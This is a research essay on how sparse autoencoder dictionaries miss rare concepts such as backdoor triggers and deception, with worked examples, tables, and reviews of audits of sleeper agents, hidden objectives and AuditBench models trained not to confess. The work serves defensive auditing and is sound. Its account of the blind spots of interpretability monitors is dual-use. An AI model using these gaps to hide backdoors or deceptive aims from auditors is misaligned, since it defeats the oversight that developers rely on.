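Suppose there are 100 kinds of deception whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that the ten most common have latents that fully absorb the general one. Those ten kinds make up about 56% of deceptive statements, so the general latent fails to activate on more than half of them. It still activates on all 90 rarer kinds. In a wider dictionary with such latents for the 50 most common kinds, the general latent would miss about 87% of deceptive statements and would respond only to the 50 rarest kinds,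 without distinguishing between them.

If the latent for a common kind of deception has absorbed the general deception latent, an auditor's alarm based on the general latent does not sound for that kind. The information is still in the dictionary, but the auditor has to know which specific latent to check. If a rare kind has no latent of its own, the alarm can sound, but the auditor can't tell from it which kind of deception triggered it. That may be acceptable if someone reviews every alarm, but it is a serious problem if the auditor needs to separate a dangerous kind from a harmless one, such as bluffing in a card game.

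A wider dictionary can give a rare concept its own latent but stop the general latent from responding to it. By Templeton and colleagues' threshold, a kind of deception that appears once in 5 million tokens would probably have no latent in a dictionary with 1 million live latents but have one in a dictionary with 12 million. The general deception latent might respond to it in the smaller dictionary but not in the larger one.

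Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found something very similar. They trained dictionaries on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and looked for the latent that best matched the prefix "a". These are the shares of cases with four longer prefixes to which that latent responded:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
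|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent failed to fire in most of those cases. The dictionary apparently had no separate latent for "ah", probably the rarest of the four, and the general latent fired in every "ah" case. This is one family of prefixes in one model, but we would expect this pattern if latents for common specific concepts stop the general latent from firing, while rare concepts are merged into it.

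The general latent reappeared in the largest dictionary, but width was probably not the main reason. That dictionary could use 128 latents per text, compared with 32 for the other two. When the team let the smaller dictionaries use 128 too, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths.

Children can merge with their parent even when there are enough latents for all of them. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family with *k* children active at once. Suppose that each child's vector is the parent's vector plus a distinguishing part of length α, and that a dictionary pays a fixed charge λ for each active latent. Using a latent for every child costs *k*λ. Using only the parent latent costs λ, plus a squared error of *k*α² from the missing distinguishing parts. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

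λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

This threshold is 2α² for two active children and about 1.1α² for ten. Frequency does not appear in it. Merging depends on how much the children differ, so closely related kinds of deception would merge first. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao call this absorption too, although here the children disappear and the parent remains.

An auditor could guard against a silent parent by monitoring the latents for all its children, but these are difficult to find. Researchers often look for pairs in which the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this test is not enough, because latents that are active very often look like parents of many unrelated ones. Absorption also makes the test reject real pairs, because the true parent is silent when the child is active. Comparing directions may work better, since an absorbing latent keeps part of the parent's direction.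 In the "short" example, though, the absorbing latent's similarity to the probe for S was only 0.12.

### Does absorption depend on frequency?

The formula predicts that common children create more pressure towards absorption, but only Jin and colleagues seem to have directly tested how absorption varies with frequency. Their C²R method adds a penalty, or regulariser, to ordinary dictionary training. For each pair of latents with similar directions, the penalty squares each latent's activations, sums the squares over a batch of tokens, takes the square root and adds the two results.

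Suppose the parent appears on 25 tokens in a batch and the child on five of them, each with a strength of 1. The two penalties then favour opposite arrangements:

| Arrangement | L1 penalty (in units of λ) | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 |
| Full absorption | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6 |

The batch penalty is larger for features that appear more often, so the team checked whether it protected rare features too little. Across the 26 first letters in Gemma-2-2B, absorption rose slightly with frequency (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.04), though the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant. Absorption rates for Q, J and X were all below 10%, no worse than those for common letters such as C and S.

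It is unclear whether Jin and colleagues trained this dictionary with the regulariser. The plot's label describes a plain Batch TopK dictionary, but they conclude that the regulariser remains effective for rare letters, which would follow only if they had used it. If they did, it probably reduced absorption most for common letters, so the link between absorption and letter frequency in an ordinary dictionary could be stronger than they measured.

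In either case, the letters in this test are parents, so the result is weak evidence that absorption does not affect rare general concepts more than common ones, perhaps because fewer of the rare concepts' children are common enough to have latents. It does not show whether a rare child is less likely to stop its parent's latent from firing. The test also covers a much narrower range of frequencies than an auditor would face, since even words that start with X are probably hundreds of times more common than Gaperon's trigger. Chanin and colleagues also found large differences between letters but did not compare them with frequency.

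C²R may also create a new risk for rare concepts. Jin and colleagues caution that it could suppress real distinctions between concepts with moderately similar directions. This might happen to a rare kind of deception that resembles a common one.

### Splitting, hedging and too few active latents

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several in a wider one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one latent for the days of the week in a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents, and separate latents for individual days in one with 49,152. Splitting does little harm to detection if the parts are easy to recognise and together cover the original concept. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l, and an auditor could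 monitor both.

Splitting uses up latents that might have represented new concepts. Bussmann and Leask estimate that only about 35% of the latents in a wider dictionary carry information that the narrower one lacked. The rest repeat or subdivide what the narrower dictionary already represented. Doubling a dictionary's width may therefore add far fewer rare concepts than the number of new latents suggests.

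Feature hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents to separate correlated concepts, so it mixes them in one latent. Suppose a single latent has to represent a parent concept and a child concept, both with strength 1. If the child is present in 20% of the parent's appearances, reconstruction error is smallest when the latent's direction is the parent's plus about 0.24 times the child's. If the child is present in only 1%, that multiplier falls to about 0.01. Unlike absorption, which adds the parent's direction to the child's latent, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's latent.

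Peng and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in their 512-latent dictionary. The latent for "a" contained the direction for "as" with a weight of 0.11, but the direction for "ah", probably the rarest prefix, with a weight of only 0.02. The rarer a concept is, the less trace of it an auditor could find by inspecting the general latent's direction.

A wrong sparsity setting can mix concepts even in a wide dictionary. If a picture shows a red triangle and only one latent can be active, a latent for "red triangle" reconstructs it better than a latent for "red" or "triangle" alone. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that the wrong limit on active latents makes the learned directions overlap, and proposed using that overlap to choose a better limit.

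Peng and colleagues' results were consistent with this. The median similarity between latents for different prefixes starting with "a" was 0.14 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 64 active per text, but 0.01 in one with 131,072 latents and 128 active. These dictionaries differed in width as well as in the limit on active latents. Peng and colleagues also proved that a large enough dictionary with the right limit can detect both parents and children. If the limit leaves room for every concept in a text, silencing the parent only frees a place that isn't needed.

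The theorem helps common families more than rare ones, because it guarantees recovery only for a family whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the families that do not fit in the dictionary. Peng and colleagues also tested embedding models, and it is unclear whether the same recovery happens inside a language model. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption in Gemma got worse in every design as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries.

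In tests by Chanin and colleagues, allowing more active latents reduced absorption. First-letter latents in dictionaries with many active latents tended to catch more of the right words but also to raise more false alarms. For a rare concept, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, so a looser limit on active latents could leave an auditor with a detector that misses few real cases but whose alarms are mostly false.

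### How nested dictionaries protect the general concept

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training the early latents to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. Jin and colleagues' version made five reconstructions, using the first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 and all 65,536 latents. Training minimised the five errors together.

Suppose the general "deception" latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for false claims about tests is in the last half. If the general latent doesn't activate on such a claim, the first four reconstructions all lack the deception component. If that component has a strength of 1, its absence adds one unit of squared error to each of them. Keeping the general latent inactive still frees a place for another latent in the full reconstruction, but that benefit now has to outweigh four errors.

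This explains why Matryoshka dictionaries had the lowest absorption in three of the four rows of Jin and colleagues' comparison. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier experiments on artificial features arranged in a tree, where nested dictionaries absorbed parent features less than ordinary dictionaries did.

Matryoshka dictionaries seem to lose little accuracy on average. Jin and colleagues scored how closely a model's predictions matched the originals when it ran on reconstructed activations, with 1 as a perfect match. At layer 12 of Gemma, Matryoshka dictionaries scored 0.960 and Batch TopK 0.962, and at layer 20 Matryoshka scored slightly higher. But these averages would not show a larger loss for rare concepts. The extra reconstructions also take more computation. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) add in *Attribution-Guided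 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs.

The nested design probably protects common parent concepts from absorption much better than rare ones. Early groups have to reconstruct as much as possible with few latents, so they mostly learn broad, frequent concepts. A general but rare concept, such as an AI system deceiving its developers, would probably end up in the last group with its children, where the design does not prevent a child from absorbing it.

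Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the early latents more stable by repeatedly retraining a dictionary and keeping the latents that mattered most for the model's predictions. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents, and new dictionaries built around it generally had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka ones. But they ranked each latent by the 99th percentile of its contribution across tokens. A latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, so the core cannot include a concept that rare, however important it is.

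## What happens when a dictionary has no latent for a dangerous concept?

An activation is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. If a model represents a trigger phrase but the dictionary has no latent for it, the information is still in one or both of these parts. Several broader latents may together convey some of it. The rest is in the error, which has no labels, so an auditor who reads lists of latents never sees it.

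### Where the information goes

Suppose the trigger phrase adds a vector of length 5 to the activations, and the dictionary has latents for Latin and for unusual words but none for the phrase itself. Those two latents might reproduce a vector of length 4. The error is at right angles to that vector and has length 3, because 3² + 4² = 5². The two latents then account for 64% of the squared length and the error for 36%. The part the latents reproduce would look much the same for any Latin inscription, so what distinguishes the trigger from other Latin is in the error. An auditor could still identify the trigger from the two latents if nothing else activated them in the same proportions, but would have to know which proportions to look for.

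In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the reconstruction error of public dictionaries for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. On new activations, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear map explaining 70–95% of its variance.

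Missing latents would explain much of this. If two features are at right angles and only one has a latent, the error is the other feature's part of the activation, which a fixed linear map can extract perfectly. A wider dictionary leaves fewer features without a latent, which is consistent with Engels and colleagues' finding that the errors of wider dictionaries were harder to predict.

They also estimated how much of the error would remain as dictionaries grew. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, a dictionary with *W* latents failed to explain roughly this share of the variance:

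0.186 + 2.708 × *W*^−0.317

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction reduced the unexplained share to about 0.122 at every width. The error therefore seems to have a nonlinear part of 12.2%, which no linear map recovers, and a linear part of 6.4%, which remains however wide the dictionary is. Only the rest shrinks with width, and Engels and colleagues attribute it to features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Their formula gives these values:

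| Latents in the dictionary | Variance unexplained | Part due to unlearned features |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 19.0% | 0.4% |

Rare concepts barely affect the last column, so its reassuring figures don't show whether a dictionary captures them. A concept active on one token in four million, like Gaperon's trigger, accounts for at most about a four-millionth of the variance, even if it makes up all of a typical activation whenever it appears. The 3.3% for a dictionary with a million latents could therefore include all the variance from more than 130,000 such concepts. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels warn that reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to how well a dictionary performs on practical tasks.

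Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of mistakes the dictionary introduces, such as activating a latent too strongly. To test this, they trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may also contain some real features. When the team ran Gemma on reconstructed activations, adding back either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

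The exact split is uncertain. As dictionary width increased, the nonlinear part did not shrink at the middle layers, but it did at some other layers. The method gave accurate estimates on artificial activations made from a real dictionary's latents, but not on sums of random vectors.

Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, so much ordinary text remains hard to reconstruct even with a larger dictionary. If an auditor searched for unknown concepts by looking for tokens with unusually large errors, a trigger would have to stand out from all of that text.

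### Probes on few examples

A linear probe reads the whole activation, so a missing latent doesn't affect it. A probe that reads only latents has less information, but this could help when examples are scarce, as they are for rare concepts. If a few clean latents capture the concept, a probe limited to them has fewer chances to learn an accidental pattern.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a probe on those. They then tested whether adding these latent probes to five standard methods, including an ordinary linear probe, improved results when they picked the method that did best on validation data for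 each task.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the user chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then reduced the training examples to as few as two and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The latent probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

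This is good evidence that latents don't make up for a shortage of examples, at least for these concepts. It is much weaker evidence about extremely rare concepts, because even a concept present in 5% of examples is 200,000 times more common than Gaperon's trigger is among tokens. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an auditor would get for each real case. If a detector raises a false alarm on only one token in 1,000, an auditor looking for something that appears on one token in four million will still get about 4,000 false alarms for each real case.

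An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents in detecting misuse of biology. Their probe used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latent probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token's activations on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage came from comparing latents with a weak alternative.

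Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, the latent can miss that concept in an unfamiliar setting. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A latent for a dangerous technique could have the same gap. However, Templeton and colleagues found many latents that responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although they had trained the dictionaries only on text.

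Latents can be useful when labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for bad grammar agreed with the panel more often than an ordinary probe did, presumably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that tests with clean labels and familiar data may underestimate latents, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the method. This objection applies only weakly to Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tested wrong labels and unfamiliar data and found that latents did worse on average.

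Templeton and colleagues reported a result more favourable to latents. For a few concepts, they made a simple probe by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where the corresponding latent succeeded. But the team had already found a latent for each of these concepts, so the comparison leaves out every concept that the dictionary missed. It also tested control over behaviour rather than detection.

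### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and latents detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

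A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents could separate them well and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds.

The team also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction, to measure how much relevant information the error contains. On familiar prompts, this probe's AUROC was about 0.002 lower than the full-activation probe's. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower. There, the full-activation probe ranked fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, while the reconstruction probe got about one in 20 wrong. The reconstruction therefore kept enough information to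 recognise the kinds of harmful prompt in the training data, but lost some that would have helped with new kinds.

Rarity probably doesn't explain this result. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap between latents and the linear probe, and adding the harmful prompts to that data made no significant difference. By contrast, adding Gaperon's trigger phrases to a dictionary's training data greatly improved their detection. A fixed phrase is easier for one latent to capture than harmful intent, which depends on the topic, the request and how the user means to use the answer.

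Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not determine the cause. The model may have no simple feature for harmful intent, or the dictionary may have missed or distorted some of the features that make up that concept. The latent probes may also have relied on accidental patterns in the training prompts. The team suspects a mixture of these. It gave SAE research a lower priority after this and other negative results.

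The dictionary did help them repair their data. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without the repair, the linear probe might also have learned to rely on question marks, so part of its success may be due to the dictionary. However, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that researchers can find such problems without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responds to most strongly.

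### Discovery and detection

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that most of these negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept before starting, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model flatter users less. Dictionaries have done better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. In one project, researchers who wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines trained a dictionary on headlines, chose the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more useful hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using standard methods for finding topics.

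Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise responds to only half of all surprising headlines. As a detector, it would miss the other half, but a researcher could still use it to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts readers, then test this by labelling the headlines without the latent.

This is a good argument about false leads, which later tests can catch, but it doesn't help with a concept that never produces a lead. Someone studying headlines can publish ten good hypotheses without worrying much about a missed eleventh, but an auditor who misses a backdoor has failed, even after finding ten harmless oddities. The successful projects also mostly concern common concepts. For example, a concept must appear in many headlines before anyone can show that it affects clicks.

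Whether a concept is known in advance and whether it is common both affect which tool can help:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Probe trained on collected examples | Probe trained on examples the auditor writes |
| Unknown | Latents, followed by a direct test | No dependable method |

An auditor who knows the trigger phrase can insert it into 1,000 prompts and train a probe, even if the phrase was rare in the model's training data. Without the phrase, the auditor has no examples to train a probe on, and a dictionary may have no latent for something that rare.

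Even if the latent exists, the auditor has to notice it. Auditors usually look for latents that are more active when the model misbehaves, which requires an input that triggers the misbehavior. A random sample of a million tokens has only about a 22% chance of containing a trigger that appears once per four million tokens, and about a 0.1% chance for one that appears once per billion. The auditor could instead search the descriptions of all the latents, about 12 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, excluding dead ones. But a search for "backdoor" would find latents for text about backdoors, and would probably miss the latent for the trigger itself if its description was "Latin mottoes".

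A more promising approach is to look for a common concept that accompanies the rare one. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger. They built a probe without any examples of the trigger, using generic pairs of statements such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted when the models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. It is unclear whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without deliberate training. The probe responds only once the trigger is in the prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to finding the trigger beforehand.

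### What dictionaries have found

The best-known latents for dangerous concepts come from Templeton and colleagues' 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries had latents for secrecy, treacherous turns, hiding one's strength and producing biological weapons. One latent was active on both discussions of backdoors in code and pictures of hidden cameras. When the team forced it to be strongly active, Claude wrote code with a backdoor, including a variable called "socket_backdoor". In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the team strengthened this latent, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

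These are general concepts with many examples in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues don't report how often each one occurred, but stories of betrayal are common. A latent for backdoors as a topic is also very different from one for a particular trigger hidden in the model itself. The team hoped that frequent discussion of a danger would help dictionaries recognise rare real cases. One latent gives this some support, because it responded both to discussions of security flaws and to code that contained them.

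Nobody could have known which dangerous concepts this search had missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. The team could count the missing London boroughs only because such a list exists for boroughs. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few features, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than training the model took. They also stressed that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety.

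A 2025 audit led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic was a fairer test, because its organisers knew the answer and would have recognised a miss. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The audit covered only one objective, and it doesn't show how well a dictionary would have done alone. The concept also wasn't rare, since the organisers had trained the model on many documents describing the flaws.

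In the same year, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens, to investigate emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The team compared the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 latents that had increased most. They then strengthened and weakened these latents to see which controlled the misbehaviour, and narrowed the list to ten. The most important was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Most of the others concerned sarcasm, fiction or harsh reviews.

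Wang and colleagues don't give frequencies for these latents, but sarcasm and fiction are common in web text, and many of the latents stay active over long passages, so a dictionary would probably find them. They acknowledge that the audit was also fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it reliably and had a version of the model from just before it began. They would have noticed if none of the latents had affected the misbehaviour, but not if the dictionary lacked a latent for some narrower cause, as long as the latents for broader causes had enough effect.

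Some of their results suggest that a dictionary can also help before the misbehaviour is visible. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the main latent had already become more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The team also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, and the main latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 descriptions and might well become suspicious. But this works only if the dictionary already has latents for the concepts involved in the change.

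A larger test gave a less encouraging result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four versions with each behaviour, 56 in all, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Access to an SAE gave it little benefit on any type of model.

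These behaviours weren't rare in training. The team taught each one with 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents, and many involve familiar concepts. Missing latents are therefore only one possible explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored useful tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from their output. The SAE tool also ran on 50 general prompts, which might not have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It kept a token only if a language model judged that the latents active there shared a theme. This filter was meant to remove noise, but it could also have removed a rare latent that was active among unrelated ones.

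### What a clean result is worth

When an auditor searches a dictionary for signs of danger and finds none, there is usually nothing to publish, and nobody can tell whether the model was safe or the dictionary lacked the relevant latent. We therefore can't use published finds like these to estimate how often dictionaries miss dangerous concepts. Even if dictionaries had latents for only 60% of such concepts, as with the London boroughs, every published example could still be a success.

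Without a miss rate, an auditor can't judge how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor, and an audit would find 60% of backdoors without ever raising a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 4%. If the audit would find only 5% of backdoors, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 9.5%. The 5% detection rate may be closer to the truth for very rare triggers, but nobody has measured it.

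Researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, have also published negative results. Most of these come from tasks in which the researchers had already named the concept and had labelled examples of it. They show that latents are often poor detectors, but not how many unknown concepts a dictionary lacks.

To measure that, someone has to plant concepts and hide them from the people searching for them. AuditBench does this for behaviours with thousands of examples. The Gaperon experiments come closer for rare triggers, but the researchers already knew which phrases they were looking for.

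## Can dictionary methods be made to find rare concepts?

The simplest way to look for rarer concepts is to train a dictionary on more text. If a concept appears on a fraction *p* of tokens, seeing it *k* times takes about *k*/*p* tokens. Nobody knows how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a latent. In Song and colleagues' experiment, latents that had been active between about 50 and 1,200 times differed a lot between training runs, so 100 examples may well be too few.

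| Frequency of the concept | Tokens for 100 examples | Tokens for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 4 million (Gaperon's trigger) | 400 million | 4 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

The public Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, according to Vafaii and colleagues. That much text would contain Gaperon's trigger at least 1,000 times, but it would contain a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens only 4 to 16 times.

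Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, so collecting its activations on a trillion tokens would take about 1.3 times as much computing as training it did. Even then, the auditor could not get 1,000 different examples from the model's training data, which contained only 250 poisoned documents. The dictionary would also need about a billion live latents.

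Researchers have tried remedies that need less compute, such as changing the training text, the loss, the optimiser, or what the dictionary has to reconstruct. A remedy is most useful to auditors if they don't need to know the concept in advance.

### Choosing the text

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tune a dictionary trained on general text on one subject, and call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder. The user supplies a small sample of the subject, called the seed, and a search tool finds similar documents in a large collection to use for the fine-tuning.

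Suppose a concept appears once per billion tokens, but only in physics texts, which make up 0.1% of the collection. Within those texts it appears once per million tokens, so getting 100 examples means running the large model on 100 million tokens instead of 100 billion. The search tool still has to go through the whole collection, but this usually takes much less compute than running the model on it. However, searching doesn't create new examples, so a collection of only 10 billion tokens would still yield about ten.

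In their main experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used a dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. Starting from a seed of 9,200 tokens of physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They then ran the model on the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well it predicted new physics text. Every search method they tried worked better than fine-tuning on the full web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on physics instructions, which are formatted differently from papers. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so the dictionary had probably learned the seed's style as well as its subject.

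To check for rare concepts, the team found the ten tokens whose scores rose most for each latent, and counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one of these lists. The specialised dictionary covered a clearly higher proportion of the rare tokens than one fine-tuned on general web text, and many of the extra tokens were physics terms. This is encouraging, but the test measures which words a latent makes the model more likely to produce, and a latent could promote a rare word without being good at detecting it.

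There are two other ways to build a dictionary for one subject. One is to train a small dictionary on the subject from scratch. The other is to train a small dictionary on the general dictionary's reconstruction errors, so that it only has to learn what the general one missed. On textbooks, with Gemma 2B, the three recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Reconstruction of the subject | Latents |
|---|---|---|
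| Fine-tune the general dictionary | Slightly better | Nearly the same as before |
| Train a small dictionary from scratch | Slightly better | Mostly common in web text |
| Train a small dictionary on the errors | Slightly worse | Rarer, newer and more specific to the subject |

Fine-tuning hardly changed which texts activated each latent, so an auditor reading those texts would have seen almost nothing new. This may be consistent with the better coverage of rare tokens in the physics experiment. Coverage depends on the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction, which can change while the latent still responds to the same texts. For an auditor looking for concepts the general dictionary missed, I would choose the dictionary trained on errors, even though it reconstructs the subject slightly less well.

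The best-known result for specialised autoencoders comes from a test of bias. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender, so its accuracy was only 24.4% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The team then switched off the latents most responsible for the reliance on gender. For the specialised dictionary, they had retrieved 8 million tokens using just five biographies as the seed. They also repeated the test with only an eighth of the original latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many concepts. The table gives accuracy for the worst group:

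| Dictionary | Latents | After switching latents off | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, reduced | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, reduced | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionaries, specialising raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced this advantage to half a point. The reduced dictionaries are more relevant here because specialising made up for most of the missing latents, and the advantage remained after retraining. But gender is a common concept in biographies, so the experiment shows that specialised latents can give finer control over a model without showing that they can detect a rare concept.

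Specialised autoencoders require the auditor to know the subject but not the exact concept. This could work well for dangerous biology, where an auditor can easily collect seed texts without knowing which techniques the model has learned. It would not work for a trigger phrase scattered through unrelated documents, because the search tool could not find it from any seed text.

### Giving badly reconstructed tokens more weight

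To give rare concepts more influence than they have on the average loss, Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) log(mean of *e*^(*t* × loss))

When *t* is close to zero, the training objective is close to the ordinary average loss. As *t* grows, the objective approaches the largest loss in the batch. An example's influence on the update is proportional to *e*^(*t* × loss).

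Consider a batch of 1,000 tokens in which 999 ordinary tokens have a loss of 1 and a token with the trigger has a loss of 5. The last column changes one of the ordinary tokens to a piece of garbled text with a loss of 7:

| Tilt *t* | Tilted loss | Weight of the trigger | Weight of the trigger with garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.004 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 75% | 1.8% |
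| 5 | 3.62 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

A tilt of 2 makes the trigger 750 times more influential, but a single piece of garbled text removes nearly all of this benefit. A tilted dictionary may therefore use its latents for noise. It could also use them for ordinary text that is hard to reconstruct, since Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that large and small dictionaries reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. A rare concept also gets no extra weight if broader latents already reconstruct it fairly well.

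Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a very small model trained on children's stories, with a dictionary of 64 latents. They set *t* to a billion, so effectively only the token with the largest error in each batch mattered. Compared with ordinary training, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, a larger tilt increased the share of covered tokens that were rare. But they scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1, so covering fewer common tokens would also have raised this share.

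Tilting made latents broader, and language models given a written description of a latent could predict more accurately when it would be active. Muhamed and colleagues see this as trading precision for recall. They suggest labelling the latents associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one is strongly active. That might help with monitoring, but an auditor trying to identify a particular trigger would prefer a narrow latent, because a broad one may also respond to many harmless phrases.

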